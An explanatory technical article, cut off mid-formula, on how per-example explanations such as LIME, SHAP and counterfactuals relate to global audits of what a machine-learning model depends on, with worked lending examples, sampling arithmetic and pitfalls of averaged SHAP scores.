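# Per-Example Explanations and Global Audits for Learning What a Model Depends On

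## What one explanation shows and what an audit must establish

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A bank's model may take in an applicant's income, address and debts and return a decision on a loan. An image classifier takes in pixels and returns a label such as "ship". Neural networks, the largest of these models, combine their inputs through so many adjustable numbers that a person can learn very little about why the model gave an output by reading them. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain these outputs, and most of their methods produce a *per-example explanation*, also called a local explanation, which is an account of why a model gave one output for one input.

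One explanation may be enough for an applicant who wants to know why the bank turned them down. A regulator wants to know what the model depends on across all applicants. That requires a *global audit*, an investigation that draws a conclusion about a model's behaviour over a stated population of inputs (the *audit population*). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made much the same distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. For the second, they proposed showing people a selection of explained predictions. Whether that works depends on what a single explanation contains and on which claim the auditor wants to make.

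### The main kinds of explanation

Most per-example explanations are *attributions*, which score each input feature's contribution to the output. A feature can be a column in a table, a word in a text or a patch of an image. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a *heatmap*, which shows how much each region contributed.

A local surrogate model approximates a complicated model near one input. The best known method is LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues. To explain why a classifier put a document in a category, LIME makes many copies of the document with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. The choice of words or patches limits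 what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photos as retro, which can't be explained by which patches are present or absent.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output, before any features are known, and then reveal the features one at a time. Each feature's credit is the change in expected output when it is revealed. Because this change depends on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, but the proof assumes some rule for what the model outputs while features are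 still hidden. The mathematical review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't specify this rule and that the choice affects the scores.

Other methods need access to the inside of a network and pass information backward through it, from output to input. The simplest computes a gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that one backward pass yields, for every pixel, how strongly a small change there would move the score for a class. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the pixels. At each layer, a unit's share of the score is split among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a score of 10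 and got 70% of its input from one neighbour, that neighbour receives 7. The total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) stresses that a gradient describes how the output would vary for nearby inputs and, strictly speaking, does not explain what produced the output.

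A counterfactual explanation names a changed input that would have led to a different output, and it gives no scores. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted the same person at £45,000. The paper's definition requires all other variables to stay constant, and its method looks for the smallest change that would alter the output. People can use the explanation without understanding the model's internals.

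These methods can disagree about one prediction without any of them being wrong. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a simple rule for scoring film reviews: 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", otherwise 0. A review containing both "good" and "nice" gets 0.7. The smallest set of words sufficient for that score is "nice" alone. SHAP-style scores give "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, because without "nice" the review would still have scored 0.6 for "good". Both explanations are *faithful*, meaning they accurately describe how the model reached its output, but they answer different questions about it.

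### Why one case may not stand for the rest

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so one explanation can show how a feature affects every case. If a credit score rises by 2 points for every £1,000 of income, an auditor who learns this from one applicant knows it for all of them. But the auditor has to look at the weight, which is different from the SHAP score. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the features are independent, a feature's SHAP score in a linear model is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets an income score of zero, even though the model uses income for everyone.

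In a nonlinear model, the weight given to each feature can vary from one input to another. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that separate one species of iris from two others. The linear one uses sepal width for every flower, while the nonlinear one uses different combinations of width and length for different flowers. Ribeiro and colleagues write that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity" and that features important across the whole model may be unimportant in a given case.

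Averaging explanations over many inputs can also fail, as Lapuschkin and colleagues show with a neural network that recognises ships. For some photos the heatmap was brightest on the wheelhouse, for others on the sails or the bow. When they averaged the heatmaps, the brightest region was the centre of the image, presumably because photographers tend to put the ship in the middle. The average is accurate about pixel positions, but an auditor who saw only the average would not learn that the network used sails or wheelhouses. Averaging hides the network's *strategies*, where a strategy is a way of reaching a prediction that recurs across many inputs, such as recognising horse photos by a copyright tag.

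### A lending rule small enough to check by hand

A hypothetical lender has an income threshold of £30,000. For applicants below the threshold, it refuses anyone whose postcode is on a certain list and approves everyone else. For applicants at or above it, the lender ignores postcode and refuses anyone who owes more than £10,000. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 fall below the threshold. In both income groups, 40% live in a listed postcode, 20% owe more than £10,000, and postcode is unrelated to debt. The lender refuses 120 people for their postcode and 140 for their debt, 260 in total.

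Ana and Ben are both among the 260 and live in a listed postcode. The table shows what happens to each decision when one fact changes and the others stay the same. It then gives the SHAP scores for refusal, computed by filling in hidden features with values from the applicant pool.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £24,000 | £45,000 |
| Debt | £4,000 | £15,000 |
| Move to an unlisted postcode | approved | still refused |
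| Debt crosses £10,000 | still refused | approved |
| Income crosses £30,000 | approved | still refused |
| SHAP score, income | +0.42 | −0.03 |
| SHAP score, postcode | +0.39 | +0.09 |
| SHAP score, debt | −0.07 | +0.68 |

Every entry is correct, but an auditor who sees only Ana's case will report that the lender judges people by where they live and how much they earn, and that debt hardly matters, which is wrong for 700 applicants in 1,000. An auditor who sees only Ben's case will report that the lender applies a sensible debt rule and ignores postcodes, and will miss the 300 people whose postcode decides the outcome. Comparing the two postcode tests shows that postcode matters for some applicants and not for others, but not how many fall into each group. The threshold could lie anywhere between £24,000 and £45,000, and the share of applicants whom the lender judges by postcode depends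 on where it lies.

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) gives a way to measure this gap. Its own example is also a loan model, in which income explains one refusal but may explain decisions in general poorly. The measure is how often an applicant gets the same decision as a second applicant who matches the first on a chosen set of features and is otherwise random. For Ana, matching on income and postcode gives the same decision every time. Averaged over all 1,000 applicants, matching on that pair gives the same decision 78% of the time, compared with 62% when applicants are matched on nothing. Matching on income and debt gives 86%, so the pair that fully explains Ana's refusal is not the best pair for explaining the lender's decisions as a whole.

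### What counts as dependence

In the table, a feature matters if the model *depends* on it, meaning that changing the feature while holding the others fixed changes the model's output on some inputs in the audit population. Auditors test for dependence with an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input or to the model's internal state, made to see whether the output changes. Two other findings are often mistaken for dependence.

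One is correlation. Suppose the 400 applicants in listed postcodes all rent their homes and the other 600 all own theirs. The lender then refuses 44% of renters and 14% of owners, although its rule does not use whether an applicant rents. If Ana bought her flat and stayed there, the lender's decision would not change. These rates do not show what the rule uses, but an auditor may still care a great deal about them because they describe what happens to renters.

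A correlation in the training data also doesn't establish that a model relies on it. In a well-known set of bird photos, waterbirds mostly appear against water, so the background is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the available data but has no proper connection to the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on such a feature. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that distinguished writing about atheism from writing about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. These figures describe only the documents, but an explanation that listed "Posting" among the influential words suggested that the classifier was using it.

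The other is information that is merely present in the model. A network could carry out the lending rule and also compute, for every applicant, an internal signal for whether the postcode is on the list. A researcher could read Ben's postcode status off that signal with perfect accuracy, but flipping the signal would not change his refusal, because nothing later in the network uses it for incomes like his. Researchers need an intervention to show that a model uses a piece of information, because finding the information inside the model shows only that the model could use it.

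### Four claims and the evidence for each

An auditor who suspects that a model depends on a feature can make four kinds of claim. The first is that the dependence exists on some inputs. The second is that it has a given *prevalence*, which is the share of the audit population on which the feature affects the output. The third is that it has a given average *effect size*, which is how much the output, or the rate of a decision, changes when the feature changes. The fourth is that the dependence is absent.

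The easiest claim to establish is that a model depends on a feature for at least one input. This takes one input from the population and a change to that feature alone that changes the output. Ana's postcode test therefore proves that the lender's rule depends on postcode. A counterfactual that alters a single feature provides the same kind of evidence if the altered input could really occur. An attribution needs a follow-up test. Ana's debt has a SHAP score of −0.07, although no change to her debt alone would reverse her refusal. The score comes from mixtures of her details with other people's. It reflects a real use of debt elsewhere in the rule, but with a less tidy model, some of those mixtures may describe nobody who would ever apply.

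One faithful explanation cannot show an auditor how a model behaves on other inputs unless the auditor already knows something about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for tabular data. It starts with all the models a reader considers possible, keeps those that give the observed prediction for the case being explained, and then keeps only those that would also have received the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step reduces the number of patterns of predictions that the remaining models can produce on a random sample of other inputs. If the model is known to be linear, the prediction and the gradient at one point leave only one possible model. But if the model can wiggle even slightly around a straight line, the gradient rules out no pattern, because a wiggle at that point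 can give it any value. SHAP scores likewise give no information about other inputs if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, but they become informative once the reader knows a limit on the depth.

There are exceptions, such as a counterfactual that is provably the closest one, which guarantees that every nearer input gets the original decision. But the search methods used in practice don't prove that the counterfactuals they find are the closest. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations. Auditors don't need certainty, though, so this doesn't rule out building an audit from single cases.

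Günther and colleagues rule out a model only when the explanations exclude it with certainty. They leave to future research the case where a reader rules models out with high probability, which is the situation of an auditor who draws cases at random from the audit population.

Measuring prevalence therefore requires a random sample and the same intervention on every case in it. In the lending example, the auditor would switch each sampled applicant's postcode status and count how many decisions flip. Across all 1,000 applicants, 300 decisions flip, or 30%. If the output is a probability rather than a yes or no, the auditor also has to specify how large a shift counts, since almost any feature will move a network's output slightly.

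To find the average effect size, the auditor records the output under both values of the feature and averages the difference. If all 1,000 applicants lived in unlisted postcodes, the lender would refuse 140 of them, and if all lived in listed ones, it would refuse 440, an effect of 30 percentage points. This equals the prevalence only because every decision affected by this rule flips the same way. If the lender added a regeneration scheme under which 300 of the better-off applicants got a loan if and only if their postcode was listed, the prevalence would double to 60%, but the average effect would drop to zero because the opposite flips would cancel. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, describe the same cancelling in partial dependence plots, common charts that trace a model's average output as one feature varies.

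It is hardest to establish that a model does not depend on a feature, yet this is the claim that single explanations most often seem to support. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then looked for changes to each student's data that would bring the prediction to the average. For one Black student, the counterfactual raised the exam score from 28.0 to 33.4, slightly raised the earlier grades and changed the student's race to white. For a white student, the same network's counterfactual raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.1, made a similar small change to the earlier grades and left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected that person's treatment, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was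 irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistics to be more useful than explanations of individual decisions for assessing systematic bias.

To establish that a model does not depend on a feature, an auditor has to try every relevant combination of inputs or prove from the model's structure that the feature cannot affect the output. The lending rule has eight combinations of income band, postcode status and debt band, so an auditor can check them all in a minute. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations, and photographs or free text have too many to check. The auditor can instead test a random sample, but if no decision flips, that shows only that the dependence is probably rare for the changes tried.

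## Choosing which examples to explain and how many

An auditor who explains 50 predictions out of 50,000 has taken a sample, so the chance of missing a strategy the model uses can be calculated. If the model uses a strategy on a fifth of the audit population, each randomly drawn example has a 0.8 chance of not showing it, and the chance that none of ten examples shows it is 0.8 to the power 10, or about 11%. If the model uses the strategy on only 1% of inputs, the auditor needs 299 random examples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

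The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can claim after finding nothing. A strategy with a prevalence above about 3% would have at least a 95% chance of appearing in 100 random examples, so an auditor who doesn't see it can put an upper bound of about 3% on its prevalence. For larger samples, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of examples.

These figures hold if the explanation reveals the strategy whenever the model uses it and the reader always recognises it. The next table gives the figures for a reader who recognises it only half the time.

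| | Reader always spots it | Reader spots it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 10 examples miss a strategy with 20% prevalence | 11% | 35% |
| Examples needed for a 95% chance of spotting a strategy with 1% prevalence | 299 | 598 |
| Upper bound on prevalence after no sightings in 100 | 3% | 6% |

Even the right-hand column is optimistic, because it treats each example as an independent chance to notice the strategy. Some readers will never notice it, perhaps because it doesn't occur to them that a hospital's watermark on an X-ray could matter. If half of readers never notice and the other half always do, the 20% strategy will go undetected in ten examples 55% of the time, and adding examples can't bring that below 50%. Adding a second reader therefore helps more than adding examples. False alarms, on the other hand, inflate the count. A reader who spots half the true cases of a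 1% strategy, but also sees it in 5% of the inputs where it is absent, will report a prevalence of about 5.5%.

Ribeiro and colleagues measured recognition in one easy case. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed its predictions for ten new photos to 27 graduate students with some machine learning training. Before seeing explanations, 12 of the 27 suggested that the classifier might be using snow or the background. After seeing explanations for the same photos, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Most real audits will be harder, because this classifier relied on snow almost everywhere and the ten photos included a husky in snow and a wolf without it, both misclassified.

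### Five ways to choose

Random selection is the simplest design, but the auditor spends most of their time on whatever the model does most often. The table compares it with four alternatives. "Existence" here means a candidate dependence that the auditor still has to confirm with an intervention. Measuring prevalence and effect size requires running the intervention on every sampled case.

| Selection | Which examples the auditor reads | Claims it supports | What it tends to miss |
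|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any input, with equal probability | Existence, prevalence, effect size, an upper bound if nothing turns up | Rare strategies |
| Stratified | A random draw within each of several known groups | The same, after weighting by group size, plus comparisons between groups | Rare strategies spread across the groups |
| Cluster-based | One or a few from each group of similar explanations | Existence of several strategies | Strategies that the clustering merges |
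| Error-focused | Inputs that the model got wrong | Existence, especially of causes of known mistakes | Strategies that produce correct answers |
| Submodular pick | A set that together mentions the most important features | Existence | Strategies that reuse features already shown |

Stratified sampling is useful when the auditor already suspects that some group gets different treatment. A group that makes up 1% of the population will be absent from 37% of random samples of 100, whereas a stratified sample can include 50 of its members. The auditor then has to weight each group's result by its share of the population. Suppose an auditor of the lender from the previous section draws 50 applicants from below the £30,000 threshold and 50 from above it. Switching postcode status flips all 50 decisions in the first group and none in the second, so half the sampled decisions change. But the two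 groups make up 30% and 70% of applicants, so the correct estimate is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 0%, or 30%. A simple random sample of 100 would give the same answer on average, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. An auditor who didn't know the rule would be unlikely to split the applicants at exactly £30,000.

For cluster-based selection, *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) suggests separating a model's strategies automatically, then having a person inspect one or a few representative examples of each. This saves a lot of reading if the separation is good. If the separation groups a rare strategy with a common one, the representative example will probably show the common one.

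Looking at errors is a poor way to find spurious features, because a model that relies on one will often be right on the available data. In the wolf study, eight of the ten predictions were correct, and the classifier used the background for those too.

### Submodular pick

Ribeiro and colleagues designed submodular pick to accompany LIME. They assume a person has the patience to read a fixed number of explanations, *B*, and try to choose *B* explanations that cover as many important features as possible without repetition.

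The procedure starts by running LIME on every input in the dataset and recording the absolute weight of each feature in each explanation. For text, a feature's importance is the square root of the sum of its weights over all inputs. The coverage of a set of explanations *V* is then

coverage(*V*) = the sum of the importance scores of all features that appear in at least one explanation in *V*.

A feature counts once, no matter how many of the chosen explanations include it. Finding the best set of size *B* is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm is greedy. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the input that raises coverage the most until it has *B* inputs. Coverage is *submodular* (an input adds less the more the set already contains), which guarantees that the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

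Suppose the explanation for each of the lender's 300 applicants below the threshold lists income and postcode, each with weight 1, and the explanation for each of the other 700 lists only debt, also with weight 1. Income and postcode each have importance √300, or 17.3, and debt has √700, or 26.5. With a budget of two, the algorithm first picks someone like Ana, who adds 34.6, and then someone like Ben, who adds 26.5. An auditor who reads these two explanations sees both of the lender's rules. If the two applicants were picked at random, the auditor would see only one rule 58% of the time.

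Now suppose only 30 applicants fall below the threshold. Income and postcode each drop to √30 (5.5), and debt rises to √970 (31.1). The algorithm picks Ben first and then Ana. The auditor reads the same two explanations as before, although the share of applicants judged by postcode has fallen from 30% to 3%.

Submodular pick can also overlook a strategy. Under the regeneration scheme described earlier, some better-off applicants get a loan only if their postcode *is* listed. Their explanations would mention postcode, which Ana's has already covered, and because the algorithm uses absolute weights, the reversed effect would not count as new. The method is also hard to apply to images, because a patch in one photo has no obvious counterpart in another. Ribeiro and colleagues left the pick step for images to future work.

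The method did well at detection in their experiments, though. They asked crowd workers to choose between the atheism-and-Christianity classifier from the previous section and one trained on the same newsgroup posts with many misleading words removed. The second classifier scored lower on held-out posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but higher on religious websites (69.0% against 57.3%). Each worker saw six documents with six-word explanations. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), 75% of workers shown random documents chose the better classifier, and submodular pick raised the proportion. In a simulation with artificial junk features, submodular pick's advantage over random choice was largest when the user saw only a few examples. Success in both tasks depends on noticing a bad feature, not on estimating how often the model uses it.

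According to the survey, explaining every input before choosing any is also slow. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain each prediction from an image network. At that speed, explaining 10,000 images would take about 69 days on one machine.

Later methods define coverage differently. In *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020) count an input as covered if it lies within a set distance of an explained one. For models with more than two classes, their chosen explanations matched 90% of the model's predictions on the 40–50% of the data they covered, while existing global methods matched 70% on all the data. In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) treat each explanation as a small predictive model and count an input as covered if at least one chosen explanation predicts the output closely enough.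 On many datasets, five explanations chosen from 500 imitated the model about as well as all 500.

Neither kind of coverage measures prevalence. If everyone in a listed postcode rents and everyone else owns, a small model that refuses low-income renters will match the lender's decision on every low-income applicant, even though the lender never considers whether they rent.

### Estimating prevalence from a chosen set

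An auditor can sample some kinds of examples more heavily than others and still estimate prevalence, as long as the selection is random and they know each example's probability of being chosen. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong. It uses a certain strategy on 40 of the errors and on 90 of the 900 correct predictions, so the true prevalence is 13%. If the auditor draws 50 errors and 50 correct predictions at random, they will find the strategy in 20 of the errors and 5 of the correct predictions, on average. That is 25% of the sample, nearly double the true prevalence. But each sampled error represents 2 inputs and each sampled correct prediction represents 18, so the weighted estimate is 20 × 2 + 5 × 18 = 130 of 1,000 inputs, or 13%. An auditor who read only errors would report 40%, and no weighting could correct this because the sample would contain no information about the other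 900 inputs.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, deal with a harder version in which each choice depends on earlier results. They wanted to estimate a model's average error while labelling as few test cases as possible. Picking the cases where the model is least certain would exaggerate the error, because these cases tend to be harder than average. So they draw each case at random with probabilities that favour the informative ones, and then weight the results. If the auditor will draw *M* cases in total from *N*, and draws the *m*th with probability *q* from those remaining, its weight is

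1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1).

When every remaining case is equally likely, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight is 1. The weight falls as *q* rises. The formula works for any quantity that has one value per input, so an auditor can replace the model's error with a 1 if an intervention flips the output and a 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is correct on average even if the auditor guesses badly about where the flips are. Good guesses make it more precise than a random sample of the same size would, but bad ones can make it very noisy because a few cases get huge weights. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds easily obtained predictions from another model to the weighted estimate, with a setting for how much to rely on them.

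This repair doesn't work for submodular pick. The standard algorithm is deterministic, so each input's selection probability is either one or zero, and inputs with probability zero can never enter the estimate. The same is true when the examples are the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, or when an analyst chose them because they were persuasive.

A sensible compromise for an auditor with time for 100 explanations is to read 60 random ones and 40 chosen by submodular pick or from the errors, using only the 60 to estimate prevalence. This weakens the estimate only slightly. If a strategy never appears among the 60, the upper bound on its prevalence is about 5%, instead of the 3% that 100 random explanations would give. The other 40 give the auditor a better chance of learning what to look for.

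### Inputs missing from the audit data

These bounds apply only to the population the auditor sampled. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes a buyer who receives an image classifier from another company. In the training data, photos of horses carried a copyright tag, and the classifier learned to use it. The buyer's own photos have no tags, so the explanations highlight the horse and the model looks sound. Once in use, the model labels a photo of a cat as a horse when the photo has a copyright tag.

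Checking 10,000 of the buyer's photos would reduce the upper bound to 0.03% of untagged photos but would provide no evidence about tagged ones. The auditor needs different inputs, either collected from actual use or made by adding tags.

Linhardt and colleagues propose changing the model instead, by weakening internal units that the buyer's data rarely activate. Their method multiplies each unit's output by *s*/(*s* + *λ*), where *s* is the unit's average squared activation on those data and *λ* sets the pruning strength. A unit keeps 90% of its output if *s* is nine times *λ*, and 10% if *s* is a ninth of *λ*. This can remove a dependence that nobody has found, but it may also weaken a unit that detects a legitimate but rare feature.

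### What people conclude from a few explanations

A well-chosen sample can still lead to a bad conclusion if the auditor generalises from it by impression. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, argue that people would never judge a classifier's accuracy from one correct answer, yet routinely judge its behaviour from one sensible explanation. They require the auditor to write each impression down as a rule that names a set of words and predicts a range for their attribution scores. They then grade the rule on three measures:

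- *Coverage* is the share of all words in the data to which the rule applies.
- *Validity* is the share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range.
- *Sharpness* measures how narrow the range is, and is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen word's score would fall outside it.

Zhou and colleagues' first example comes from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48 and "for" had a score of −0.02, which suggests that the model responds to strongly positive words and ignores grammatical filler. The first half of that impression, written as a rule, is that any word more positive than "memorable" scores between 0.48 and 1. The rule covers 1.6% of words and has a sharpness of 99.8%, but its validity is only 3.1%. To raise validity to about 90%, they had to widen the range to −0.01 to 1, which reduced sharpness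 to 28.6%. The widened rule supports only the weaker claim that very positive words rarely count against a review.

The second half was not much more accurate. Only 64% of filler words scored between −0.05 and 0.05. Their scores also leaned positive, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to how SHAP hides words. Removing "the" or "of" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which the model rates more negatively. On a larger set of sentences, the names of actors and directors had small scores in either direction, contrary to another early impression that they made predictions more positive.

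Zhou and colleagues also simulated readers who form rules from 1, 10 or 30 explanations, and tested the rules on 1,910 other sentences. With ten random explanations, a range fitted to the observed scores of filler words had a validity of 84%. With ten chosen by submodular pick, validity was 72%, because a varied selection under-represents common words. When the simulated reader averaged the observed range with a prior belief that filler words hardly matter, validity with the random examples fell to 56%, partly because the new range was narrower. No other rule formed from ten explanations had a validity above 80%.

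Their own set of nine rules, which took about three hours to write, covers every word with 89% validity. But the rules' ranges are so wide that a random score would fall inside them about 74% of the time. The rules also describe attribution scores, so a claim about what the model depends on still has to be tested with an intervention.

People also read things into an explanation that it doesn't contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 crowd workers in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts the risk of chronic disease from seven health measurements. These were a ranking of the features by overall importance, a counterfactual, a view of the model's full structure, and a chart of how a patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary. For each explanation, participants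 judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them.

On statements that the explanation settled, 85% of participants were right about the chart, 68% about the importance ranking, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model's structure. On statements that it left open, the best result was 39%, for the counterfactual, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers. Participants also over-interpreted the chart and the ranking most often, although they understood these two best. Many people thought the two measurements in the chart were the most influential of the seven, but the researchers had picked them at random from those that the model used.

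Some of this may come from the format, since people expect a quiz question to have an answer. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. But on the importance ranking and the model's structure, participants who wrongly judged an open statement to be true or false were significantly more confident than those who recognized it as open. Professional auditors would probably do better than this group, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Still, participants who scored well on the settled statements did not do significantly better on the open ones.

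## Averaging feature scores over a dataset

An auditor can compute explanations for thousands of inputs and combine the scores into one number per feature, usually by averaging the absolute values of SHAP scores. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists recent scientific papers that do this, on subjects from drinking water to invasive plants.

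### From SHAP scores to a global score

The most common version, interventional SHAP, fills in hidden features with values from the dataset. For an input *x* and a set *S* of revealed features, let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in *S* keep their values from *x* and the rest take the values of a randomly drawn member of the dataset. With *d* features, the score of feature *i* is

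*φᵢ*(*x*) = the sum, over all sets *S* that exclude *i*, of *w*(*S*) × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)].

The weight *w*(*S*) is 1/(*dm*), where *m* is the number of such sets of the same size as *S*. The global score is the average of |*φᵢ*(*x*)| over the dataset.

Averaging signed scores can hide a feature completely. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Revealing one feature alone leaves the expected output at 0, and revealing the second moves it to *x*₁*x*₂, so each feature's score is *x*₁*x*₂/2, which is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half. The signed average is 0 and the mean absolute score is 0.5, although flipping either feature always reverses the output.

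Taking absolute values doesn't help with rare features. Suppose the output is *A* + 0.05*B*, where *A* equals 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, and *B* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. *A* scores 0.99 when it is present and −0.01 when it is absent, so its mean absolute score is about 0.02. *B* always scores +0.05 or −0.05, so its mean absolute score is 0.05. *B* therefore ranks well above *A*, although switching *A* moves the output by 1 and switching *B* moves it by only 0.1.

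*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the mean absolute score and the mean squared score as the two most common aggregates. Here *B* has the higher mean absolute score, but *A* has the higher mean squared score (0.0099 versus 0.0025). If *A* occurred in only 0.1% of cases, *B* would be higher on both. An auditor searching for rare dependences should check each feature's largest scores as well as its average.

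The ranking can also mislead when nothing is rare. For the lender from the first section, the mean absolute scores are 0.22 for debt, 0.14 for postcode and 0.12 for income, so postcode ranks above income. But moving applicants across the income threshold changes 44% of decisions, while switching their postcode status changes 30%.

### A feature that scores zero and still matters

People also use low averages to dismiss features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a feature can't be safely ignored just because its average score is zero. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring in a plane, with one feature for each axis. The model's output varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP score is zero at every point on the ring.

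A version with four data points is small enough to check by hand. The features are east–west and north–south position, and the table gives the model's output for each combination. Only the four positions in bold appear in the data, and each appears equally often.

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | −3 | **0** | 3 |
| Middle | **1** | 0 | **−1** |
| South | −3 | **0** | 3 |

Within the data, east–west position alone determines the output. SHAP scores this feature for the western point by averaging two changes in expected output. If north–south position is already known, revealing "west" raises the expected output from 0 to 1. If nothing is known, revealing "west" lowers it from 0 to −1, because SHAP combines "west" with the north–south positions of all four points, and half of those combinations are corners with an output of −3. The two changes average to 0. For the eastern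 point, the changes have the opposite signs and also average to 0, and for the other two points both changes are 0. East–west position therefore has a mean absolute score of 0, while north–south position gets 0.5 even though it never changes an output within the data.

The problem comes from the corners, which the data never include. The model's outputs there don't affect its accuracy, but SHAP uses them in every average that mixes values from different points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their counterexamples by linear programming. SHAP scores are weighted sums of the model's outputs, so a solver can hold the feature's scores at zero on the data while maximizing how much the outputs vary with the feature. Someone can also hide a dependence from an auditor by changing the model's outputs at the corners.

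Their solution starts from the *extended support*, which contains every combination of the values that each feature takes in the data, whether or not the combination itself occurs. In the example, this is all nine cells. They proved that a model's output is independent of a feature throughout the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP score is zero at every point in it. East–west position scores −2 in the western corners and +2 in the eastern ones, so the model's output depends on it.

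The proof splits the SHAP score into two parts, an average of the expected outputs with the feature revealed and an average with it hidden. If the score is zero everywhere, the two parts are equal, and since the second cannot vary with the feature, neither can the first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the averaging that produces the first part is reversible, and that reversing it never introduces dependence on a feature that the average didn't depend on. The model therefore cannot vary with the feature.

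The auditor shuffles each column of the data independently and computes SHAP scores for the shuffled rows. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled rows fall in the corners, and the mean absolute score of east–west position rises from 0 to 0.5.

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1 and a feature's mean absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most *ε*. Then there is a function that ignores the feature and whose mean squared difference from the model is less than *d*²*ε*. A similar bound, with an added term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular method for approximating SHAP scores, even if its approximations are poor.

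The bound is loose. A function that always returns 0.5 is within 0.25 of any such model, so the bound is informative only if the average score is below 0.0025 with ten features, or below 0.0001 with 50. The bound also averages over shuffled rows, so the error on real inputs could be much larger if realistic combinations are a small share of those rows.

Neither theorem shows that a feature with a higher score matters more. In the example, north–south position also scores 0.5 after shuffling, entirely because of combinations that never occur. This is a serious limit because most of the scientific papers that Bhattacharjee and colleagues list use the scores to pick out the top features. The same researchers say that better methods exist for removing features.

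### Combining word scores

For text, an auditor can combine a word's scores from every place it occurs. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) studies this for Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME. Anchors keeps one word of a document in place while a language model replaces others at random. If the prediction stays the same often enough, the method flags the word as an anchor.

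Some flags are mistakes, and frequent words accumulate more of them. Taking the square root of a word's total, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for LIME, therefore favours frequent words like "the". Dividing the total by the number of occurrences favours rare words instead, since a word that occurs once and is flagged gets a perfect score.

Mor and colleagues' correction assumes that a flag is genuine with probability *α* and that mistaken flags fall on words as often as those words appear unflagged. The corrected score is

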